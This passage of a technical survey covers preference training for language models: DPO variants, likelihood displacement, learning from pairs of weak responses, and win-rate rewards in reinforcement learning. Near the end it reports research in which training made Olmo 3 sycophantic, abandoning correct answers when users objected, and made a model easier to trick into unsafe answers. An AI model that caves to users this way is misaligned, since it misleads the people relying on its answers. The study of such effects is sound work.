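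Huang and colleagues tested the method on InternVL3 models, which answer questions about images. They suspected that when words supported by the image lose probability, words that are merely common in text replace them, and the model describes objects that aren't there. In their plots of DPO training, the chosen responses' average score rose early and then fell back to about +2, while the rejected responses' average fell to about −25. The fall in the chosen responses' score doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement, because +2 is still above the reference model's level of zero. With the new loss, the averages ended near +10 and −20, so the margin was slightly larger, about 30 instead of 27.

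On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 88.5 to 86.9. The new method raised it to 89.2, slightly above DPO-Shift's 89.0. The new method's lead over DPO-Shift was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 89.3 against 86.9. The training pairs are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

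### Replacing the drift penalty

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the KL divergence, the drift penalty from which DPO is derived. The divergence is the sum over responses of π_ref t ln t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Each term is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37. If the penalty covers every response, they can't all fall to 37% of their reference probability, because probabilities must add up to one. But the DPO loss can also be derived from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. That penalty is smallest when every response in the dataset has fallen to 37% of its reference probability and the freed probability has moved to responses outside the dataset.

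The researchers prove that this happens whenever some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it. The best policies then give each compared response at most 37% of its reference probability. Since a prompt typically has only two responses in the dataset, the condition is easy to meet. They conclude that f should have its minimum at t = 1 or above, and they choose f(t) = (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this function gives a loss they call SquaredPO:

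$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\ln t^+}{t^+} - \beta\,\frac{\ln t^-}{t^-}\right)$$

Dividing by t, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, makes the loss much more sensitive to responses that have lost probability. A response that falls to a fifth of its reference probability scores −8.0, compared with −1.6 under DPO. A modest fall in the rejected response's probability is therefore enough to make the loss small, which weakens the push to lower it further. The chosen response's score, ln t / t, peaks when t is e, so the loss pushes its probability back down once it exceeds about 2.7 times the reference.

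The condition on f removes one cause of displacement but doesn't rule displacement out. With β = 1, policy B's loss is still lower than policy A's, at almost exactly zero compared with 0.0002. Pipano and colleagues note that they proved their condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient. In their Reddit experiment, chosen responses still lost probability, though much less than with DPO, and the largest drops disappeared. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.2% kept losing it in every later pass.

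The SquaredPO model's win rate against the reference model was 50.8% after one pass, 50.6% after two and 51.0% after four. It avoided DPO's collapse, but its summaries were hardly better than the reference model's. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks, with 7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO on MT-Bench. The researchers used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might improve SquaredPO's results.

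### Keeping the pair's total probability steady

Im and colleagues' method, N-DPO, aims to stop probability from leaving the pair. They add a penalty on changes in the two responses' combined probability:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \left(\ln \frac{p(y^+) + p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+) + p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2, \qquad p(y) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so p(y) is a kind of average probability per token. Without this adjustment, small changes per token would add up to very large changes in the probability of a long response. The DPO part of the loss uses the same adjusted probabilities.

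If the responses in the earlier example are single tokens, policy A raises the pair's total probability from 0.30 to 0.42 and policy B lowers it to 0.042. The penalty is 0.11λ for A and 3.87λ for B. The policy can still learn the preference without penalty by moving probability from the rejected response to the chosen one while keeping the total the same.

The penalty covers the whole pair, but it mainly affects the few least likely tokens, which dominate the gradient as they do in DPO. These include the outliers that account for much of the displacement under DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, N-DPO greatly reduced the largest drops in token probability and had little effect on the other tokens' changes. The probability of the chosen responses stayed roughly level during training.

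With this protection, the trained Llama model could still tell good responses from bad ones. Its scores ranked 77% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 75% for DPO. The table compares the methods that Im and colleagues tested on this model. Two of them, SimPO and N-SimPO, use no reference model in their preference loss. SimPO scores a response by its probability under the policy, adjusted for length, and N-SimPO adds N-DPO's penalty to SimPO.

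| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Average change on seven multiple-choice tests | UltraFeedback pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 18.8% | – | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.25 | 74.7% |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.04 | 77.2% |
| SimPO | 26.7% | +1.14 | 76.2% |
| N-SimPO | 25.5% | +3.69 | 75.8% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.1% | +0.53 | 37.7% |
| DPOP | 15.9% | +1.38 | 61.9% |

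SimPO had the highest win rate on this model. Adding the penalty to SimPO lowered the win rate slightly but raised the average score on the multiple-choice tests.

For both the Mistral and OLMo models, N-DPO also had a higher win rate than DPO and did better on the multiple-choice tests. For Mistral, however, its average on those tests was about one point below the reference model's, while the SFT term raised the average by 3.9 points. Setting λ to zero gave worse results on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the penalty helps, not just the adjustment for length. These comparisons come from the paper that proposed N-DPO, and developers of the rival methods might have tuned them better.

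### Whether preventing displacement improves the model

Preventing displacement and improving the model are different goals. DPO raised the win rates of all three models that Im and colleagues tested, even though it tends to lower the probability of chosen responses. DPO-Shift with a weight of 0.5 protected that probability more than plain DPO but gave worse answers. The refusal experiment with filtered pairs achieved both goals, as did N-DPO on Llama.

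Displacement does the most harm when the likely alternatives to the chosen response are much worse. When a request is unsafe, for example, the alternative to refusing is complying, and a developer can measure the harm directly by checking how often the trained model refuses. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so losing one of them may do no harm.

The value of keeping the chosen response likely also depends on how good that response is. If both responses to a prompt are poor, a better policy would make both less likely and shift their probability to better responses. An SFT term works against this by pulling the policy towards the chosen response, and N-DPO's penalty works against it by keeping the pair's total probability where it was.

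## Improving a model with pairs of weak responses

A loss on the margin doesn't depend on how good the chosen response is, so a model may improve even when it trains on pairs in which both responses are worse than what it already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They call the gap in quality between the two responses the delta.

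### The two conditions

Write μ(x, y) for the quality, or utility, of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis says that there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, y⁺) > μ(x, y⁻), that meet two conditions:

- **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does nothing.
- **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen response.

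The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, so a gap that fails to help doesn't refute it.

### Why a gap can be enough

Suppose that one model, C, writes every chosen response and another, R, writes every rejected one. If y and z are two responses to the same prompt, C writes y and R writes z with probability C(y)R(z), and the reverse happens with probability C(z)R(y). The chance that y is the chosen one is therefore

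$$\frac{C(y)R(z)}{C(y)R(z) + C(z)R(y)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{C(y)}{R(y)} - \ln\frac{C(z)}{R(z)}\right)$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the score of y is ln(C(y)/R(y)). Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that this log-ratio is the reward that best explains the labels. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

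$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{C(y)}{R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the policy's starting probabilities by a power of the ratio of C's probabilities to R's. C only has to be better than R, not good in itself.

For example, on a question with one right and one wrong answer, suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time before training, C 70% and R 60%. C's odds of being right are 1.56 times R's, so at β = 1 training raises the model's odds from 4 to 6.2.

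| Training | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Perfect imitation of C | 70% |
| Prefer C over R, β = 1 | 86% |
| Prefer C over R, β = 0.1 | 99.7% |
| Prefer R over C, β = 1 | 72% |

The calculation assumes that C is more reliable than R on this question. It also assumes that training reaches the best policy, which the few comparisons in a real dataset don't guarantee.

### Three headings over two

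Geng and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for responses with an exact number of headings, and kept those with the right count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its responses to new prompts.

| Training | Average headings per response |
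|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings, but training it to prefer those responses to ones with two headings made it write far more. In one example, preference training raised the number of headings from 5 to 89 because the model put nearly every word in bold.

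A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that at the start of a response, and again after each heading, the policy adds another heading with probability q and otherwise adds no more. The probability of exactly n headings is then (1 − q)qⁿ, and the average is q/(1 − q). The factor 1 − q cancels when we compare three headings with two:

$$\ln \pi(3) - \ln \pi(2) = \ln q$$

The DPO loss therefore falls whenever q rises, and it keeps falling after the average has passed three. Choosing q to match the averages in the experiment gives these values:

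| Average headings | q | Probability of exactly 2 | Probability of exactly 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 (before training) | 0.855 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| 81.1 (3 over 2) | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1.1 (2 over 3) | 0.524 | 0.131 | 0.068 |

When the policy averages 81 headings, it is almost eight times less likely to write the chosen response than before training. This drop is called likelihood displacement. The margin is then 0.144 and can't exceed 0.157, which it would reach only if the policy never stopped adding headings. By contrast, SFT on responses with three headings has its lowest loss at q = 0.75, where the policy averages three headings.

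So the pair trains the model to use more headings without setting how many. DPO adds to this because it has no finite target margin. But part of the overshoot may have another cause, because a model trained with SFT on responses with nine headings also used far more than nine.

Overshoot does little harm when the quality has a natural limit. For example, a model can't be correct more than 100% of the time. Headings, length and politeness have no such limit, and too much of any of them makes a response worse. Developers can reduce overshoot by using a larger β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, or by stopping training earlier.

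### Preferring weak responses to weaker ones

The hypothesis came from a pilot experiment on general ability. Geng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback pairs and removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was rated 1176, on the remaining pairs. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO and fell to 56.1 with SFT on the chosen responses. The score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO and fell to 54.0 with SFT.

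Ratings compare models overall, so some of the remaining responses may still have been better than Llama's own. Another experiment, with 50,000 prompts, ruled this out by using the 8B model's own responses as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
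| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

The 0.4-point gain is small, and much of it could be due to chance. However, reversing the pairs lowered the score, as expected if the gap between the two responses matters. The 3B model sometimes gave the better answer, so some of the labels were wrong, but the training still worked.

### Matching a recipe that used much stronger models

The gains were larger for a model that had been through SFT but not preference training. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base model into an assistant. For its preference data, strong models with up to about 72 billion parameters answered about 271,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used one small model to write every chosen response and the next smaller model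 in the same family to write every rejected one, without scoring any of the responses. Generating the data with a 3B model took about 6% of the original computation.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu-3-8B's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
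| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small-model recipe and the original one are effectively tied, since a 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much and the researchers picked the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team had also done. GPT-4o relabeled the 3B-over-1.5B pairs and agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of them. Training on its labels gave a score of 62.9. The recipe also raised another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

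Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model in training, but scored about twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2). Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test therefore came from training on responses from a stronger model. IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions, is a clearer example of learning from a weaker one. Qwen scored 64.0 there and Tülu 71.3, and DPO raised Tülu's score to 78.6. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than Tülu on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and training on its responses raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

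### How large the gap and how good the chosen response must be

Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each pair, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. To measure the gap between the models in a pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data, which came from many models, fitted the same curve.

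The chosen response also has to be reasonably good. The 1.5B model was far weaker than the model being trained, and its responses led to less improvement than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. But once the model writing the chosen responses was about as strong as the one being trained, using a stronger one added little. In the best case, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than SFT on the 72B model's responses. This comparison somewhat disadvantages SFT, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong demonstrations and may have had little left to gain from more.

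Two datasets made the model worse than before training. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Training lowered the log-probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both are much better than what the model writes, because it makes good behaviour less likely. The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was also small in these datasets, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the small gap or the high quality of the rejected responses caused the decline.

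### A theorem for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also prove that a gap between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The correct label is 1 if the dot product of x with a fixed vector θ\* is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The student θ₀, the better teacher θ_c and the worse teacher θ_r are vectors that classify inputs by the same rule, each used in place of θ\*. A classifier's accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π, where α is the cosine of the angle between its vector and θ\*.

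For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen one and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is the negative difference between their log-probabilities. It has no logistic function around it, so unlike in DPO the push never fades. If the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. On average, with both teachers scaled to length 1, the update moves the student in the direction

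$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

The component of v along θ\* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, however poor both are. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. Training can therefore improve the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_v) > 0$$

Here e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student (also scaled to length 1) and of v that are perpendicular to θ\*. The first term is the useful signal and the second is the overlap between the errors. With many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so if the teachers' errors are random, the overlap is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

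The theorem promises an improvement only if training stops at the right time. The total update in this example is λv, where λ grows with the length of training. If the student has length 1 and the errors are exactly perpendicular, its accuracy changes as follows:

| λ | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 71.2% |
| Without limit | 57.0% |

The best possible gain is 0.2 percentage points. Training for more than about twice the best length leaves the student worse than it started, and eventually worse than both teachers. The better teacher is wrong on about 39% of the inputs where the two teachers disagree, and the student learns from those mistakes too.

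The theorem explains why the direction can be right when both examples are poor. It gives little indication of how large the gains are in language models. It also assumes random errors, which is doubtful for these models because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

### Which differences within a pair matter

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of gap. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the models that write the chosen and the rejected responses. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two responses in a single pair, which can vary from pair to pair even with the same two generators.

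In one experiment, researchers trained Nemotron-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 16,500 maths problems. For one dataset, they labelled s1-7B's responses as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected, without checking any answers. Both models are much weaker than Nemotron-8B: on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, s1-7B solved 18.5% of the problems, s1-3B 4.8% and Nemotron-8B 61.0%. DPO on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B's maths about as much as DPO on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which responses with verified correct answers were chosen over responses with incorrect ones. SFT on s1-7B's responses made Nemotron-8B worse.

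The researchers then widened the generator-level gap by replacing s1-7B with stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B, while s1-3B kept writing the rejected responses. Maths scores hardly changed, perhaps because the model was already good at maths, but scores on science questions and programming rose steadily. A judge model rated the responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities: correct use of the given facts, a sensible overall strategy, steps that follow from each other, accurate calculation and little irrelevant text. All five gaps widened together (the gap in how well the steps follow went from 0.96 to 2.08, for example), so we can't tell from this experiment which quality was responsible.

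To test whether the final answer matters most, Lee and colleagues sampled pairs from a single model, Nemotron-4B, for 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on maths before training. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect answer to another raised it to 71.9%. Even training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones improved the score. On science questions, the scores for the four combinations of correct and incorrect answers differed by only 0.6 points, and were slightly higher when the rejected answer was incorrect.

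Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. But they didn't build these pairs so that the chosen response had better reasoning, and when an incorrect response was chosen over a correct one, its reasoning was probably worse on average. Some of the gain may come from preference training on such text, whichever response is preferred. For Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, reversing the pairs lowered the score.

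Choosing pairs by their sample-level gap gave more direct evidence. The researchers picked the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B responses with the widest gap in each quality. Training on 5,000 pairs gave results close to those from all 16,500, and within 0.65 points on hard maths problems. Selecting by how well the steps follow from each other worked most consistently, but the qualities overlap, and 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by this measure were also in the top 1,000 for strategy. Preference training often needs less data than developers have, so a comparison with 5,000 random pairs would show how much the selection itself adds.

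### Adoption in Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, adopted the method within months. For the version that reasons before answering, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Few open models had visible reasoning at the time, so the team lacked the varied pool of models that its earlier method relied on. The developers filtered only the chosen responses because they thought an incorrect rejected response may provide a useful contrast. They also found that it was important to stop training early, which is consistent with the risk of overshoot.

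*Olmo 3* relies on the gap between the responses, but its chosen responses came from a strong model, so it doesn't test the claim about weak responses. For the version of the model that answers directly, it combined 125,000 of these pairs with 125,000 that GPT-4.1 had selected from the responses of 23 models, and it reports that the two kinds of data gave complementary gains.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training another open model on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO left it less accurate than it had been after SFT. The problem went away when the team switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks, and it had not appeared with an ordinary model. The failure therefore seems to come from the training setup rather than the pairs.

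### Other differences between the two models

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, training strengthens every trait that distinguishes the first model from the second, including unwanted ones. Blank and colleagues studied a case of this in Olmo 3. They asked the 7B model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

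Most of the increase came from the pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The model gave in 35% of the time when trained on these pairs alone, and only 0.6% of the time when their labels were reversed. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in, as expected if training multiplies probabilities by the ratio between the generators. SFT on the chosen responses increased the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

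The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% contained a multi-turn conversation, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model giving in. Measuring how often each generator gives in would have revealed the problem, but reading the data would not have.

Safety can change in the same way. In Geng and colleagues' best recipe, the 3B model was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, so the rejected response was the safer one. After training, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, which suggests that the prompts shared by the two datasets explain part of the loss.

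Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily a fixed pair of generators gives away its labels. If the chosen model uses some feature in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_r, a rule that looks only at the feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

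If one model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, a rule that uses bold text to guess which model wrote a response is right 75% of the time, however much data the developer collects. In pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset that a judge had built from many models. Length did little to distinguish two OLMo 2 models, but a simple classifier using only formatting could still tell their maths answers apart fairly well, and it separated another pair of models perfectly.

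Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the judged data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. With the same prompts but responses from single pairs of generators, the average change was −0.14 points. The models fitted the single-pair labels much more closely during training but did no better on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned the features that revealed the labels.

These results conflict with the recipe that matched Tülu 3. Differences between the datasets could matter. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones on average, so a preference for length couldn't have helped. But length can't explain the whole conflict, because the pairs from OLMo 2 models also lacked a clear difference in length and still did poorly. Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pairs that had worked best before.

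Using more generators helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by benchmark score, sorted them into three tiers and drew the two responses for each prompt from different tiers. This meant the same habits no longer always appeared on the chosen side. The average gain was larger than with a single pair of generators for three of the four models they trained, rising from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma-2-2B, but hardly changed for Mistral-7B. All the gains stayed well below those from the judged data.

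## Rewarding a response for beating another during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward each of the policy's new responses for beating another response instead of for its reward model score. What the policy learns then depends on which responses it has to beat.

### One training step

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used win rates as the rewards to train an image generator, but the method works the same way for text.

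Suppose the policy writes four responses, and a judge model compares all six pairs and picks a winner in each. In a group of G responses, the win rate of response i is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y_i \text{ beats } y_j)$$

where the indicator is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the judge ranks the four responses consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the best two responses more likely and the other two less likely.

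Comparing every pair takes much more computation in large groups, since eight responses make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, switching from scores to comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two schemes that need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament needs roughly n log n comparisons for n responses, and comparing every response with a single sampled one needs about n. The second scheme is noisier because a response's result depends on which opponent the program draws.

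### The same response in two groups

Suppose a response of quality 7 appears in two groups, once with three responses of quality 5 and once with three of quality 9. The judge always picks the better response, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Group | Win rate of the 7 | Win rate of each other response | Advantage of the 7 | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
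| 7, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 2/3 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

As with REINFORCE Leave One Out, the update depends on the other responses in the group, so it can make the same response more likely in one group and less likely in another. If all four responses to an unsafe request are harmful, the one the judge prefers to the other three still has a win rate of 1, and the update makes it more likely.

Absolute scores would give the same advantages in both groups, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Win rates change the advantages when the gaps between scores are uneven. For scores of 9, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, the advantages are 1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.63, so the update makes only the best response more likely. Converting the scores to win rates gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update then also makes the response that scored 5.1 more likely, even though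 it is far below the best one and barely better than the other two.

### A fixed comparator

The simplest opponent is the frozen reference model. Training then rewards the policy for responses that beat the reference model's, usually with a penalty for diverging from that model. IPO maximizes the same objective using a fixed set of response pairs.

The reward signal weakens as the policy gets better at beating the reference model. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy's typical response beats the reference model's 99% of the time. A response that scores one point higher wins 99.6% of the time, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Against an equally good opponent, the same improvement would raise the win rate from 50% to 73%, a gain about 37 times larger.

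Once every response beats its opponent, they all get the same reward, which has no effect on the average update. Only the drift penalty still affects the update, pulling the policy back towards the reference model. The same happens when the opponent always wins. GRPO's rescaling can enlarge small differences in reward, but it also enlarges the judge's errors, and it has no effect when every response in the group has the same win rate.

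### Siblings from the same policy

Comparing responses within a group avoids this problem because the opponents improve along with the policy. The objective at each step is to beat what the current policy would typically write.

When responses to the same prompt are compared with each other, their average win rate is always one half, since every comparison produces one win and one loss. The average can't rise as the model improves, so a developer has to measure progress another way, such as by comparing the policy with an older version. When the responses are equally good, a judge that can declare ties gives each a win rate of one half and the update is zero, but if the judge must name a winner, its arbitrary choices still spread out the win rates and the policy trains on noise.

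### An opponent that moves with the policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the choice of opponent as part of a two-player game. They first train a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a random person prefers y to y′. Because it gives no separate score to each response, it needs neither the Bradley–Terry assumption nor a zero point for each prompt. Each player then picks a policy, and a player's payoff is the chance that its response wins. The objective is

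$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy does as well as possible against its hardest rival. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. No rival policy can beat it more than half the time.

At each training step, the policy writes a response y, the opponent writes y′, and the update moves the policy in the direction

$$\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

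The constant τ sets the strength of the drift penalty. Munos and colleagues derived the opponent from the policy being trained, so they didn't train a second model. In one version, the opponent averages the current policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for each next token and samples from the result. In another, its weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. At the equilibrium, the average update is zero. Without the drift penalty, this means that every response the policy gives wins exactly half its comparisons against responses sampled from the policy.

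The researchers compared different mixtures on summarizing Reddit posts. Google's PaLM 2 judged the trained models against each other and against the SFT model, which was both their starting point and the reference model.

| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Wins against the SFT model | Wins against the model trained only on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 21.1% |
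| 75% | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 49.9% |
| 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| 0% (the policy itself) | 98.3% | – |

The model trained against the SFT model beat it 94.3% of the time but won only 21.1% of its comparisons with the model trained against itself. It also beat the SFT model least often of the five models, even though it was trained to do exactly that. One would expect this if its training signal had faded. All five models beat the SFT model so often that it is hard to tell from those win rates which is best.

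Mixing a small share of the reference model into the opponent worked better than mixing in none, but every method used the same settings, and tuning each one separately might change their ranking. The model trained with the 12.5% mixture also won 59.8% of its comparisons with a model trained by ordinary RLHF. Munos and colleagues caution that this does not prove their method is superior, because the two methods used different learned models to supply the reward.

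### Three responses with no best one

The game matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three labellers each give a score to three responses.

| Response | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Three labellers can each rank responses A, B and C consistently while their majority preferences form a cycle. If labellers 1 and 2 prefer A to B, labellers 1 and 3 prefer B to C, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority. Political scientists call this Condorcet's paradox. One person can produce the same cycle by judging on three qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picking whichever response is better on two of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives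 both examples.

A policy that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time, and always answering B or C has the same weakness. The equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. Every response wins half its comparisons against that mixture, so no rival can do better. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a randomized optimal policy also exists for problems with endless sequences of decisions, and that it needs no memory of earlier steps. Their proof assumes that every policy's long-run behaviour is independent of where it started. With an ordinary reward, there is always an optimal policy that never randomizes, but the cycle shows that this isn't always true for pairwise preferences.

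The equilibrium policy is only guaranteed not to lose a majority vote to any other policy. Whichever response it gives, there is another that two thirds of the labellers would have preferred.

Training against siblings may never settle at the equilibrium. If the policy mostly answers A, then C wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common. B then does well against C, and A against B. Munos and colleagues note that such methods can circle around the equilibrium, and they prove that mixing the reference model into the opponent in the right proportion prevents this. In the game with the drift penalty, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is then at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. This bound is loose, since with τ = 0.1 it allows a divergence of 0.8 after 1,000 steps. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately, which isn't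 true of a language model.

### Fitted scores that depend on the comparisons

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to cyclic preferences gives scores that depend on which responses the developers compared. Munos and colleagues prove this for any preferences that the model can't fit exactly. Their Theorem 2 covers a reward model that has unlimited data and can give each response any score. If the best fit gets the probability wrong for even one pair, some other way of sampling the same responses gives different margins.

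The proof uses the fact that, when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from a distribution π, the best-fitting model gives each response the correct average chance of beating a draw from π. The model can still be wrong about individual opponents. If one of those opponents becomes more common, the model's error on it gets more weight, so the averages no longer match and the scores have to change.

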